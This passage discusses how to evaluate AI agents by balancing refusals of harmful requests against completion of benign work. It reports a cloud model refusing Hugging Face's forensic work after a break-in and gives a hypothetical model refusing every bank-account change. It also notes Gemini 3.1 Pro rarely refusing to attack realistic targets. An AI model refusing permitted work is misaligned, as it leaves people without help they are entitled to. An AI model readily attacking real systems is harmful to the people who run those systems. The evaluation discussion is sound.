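Counting only refusals of harmful requests is misleading, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* reports that when Hugging Face was investigating a break-in to its systems, its main cloud model refused to help with the forensic work. Switching to an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, delayed the company's response. Counting only completed work is just as misleading. Jones and colleagues calculate a utility score by multiplying an agent's success rate on practice servers by the share of harmless tests it doesn't refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 74%, but it also hardly ever refused to attack the realistic red targets.

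The accounts-payable company therefore also needs a margin for its benign set. For instance, it could require the new version's completion rate on harmless tasks to be no more than three percentage points below the old version's. If the new version refuses every change of bank account, it will pass all 60 of those fraud cases, but clerks will have to handle every genuine change themselves.
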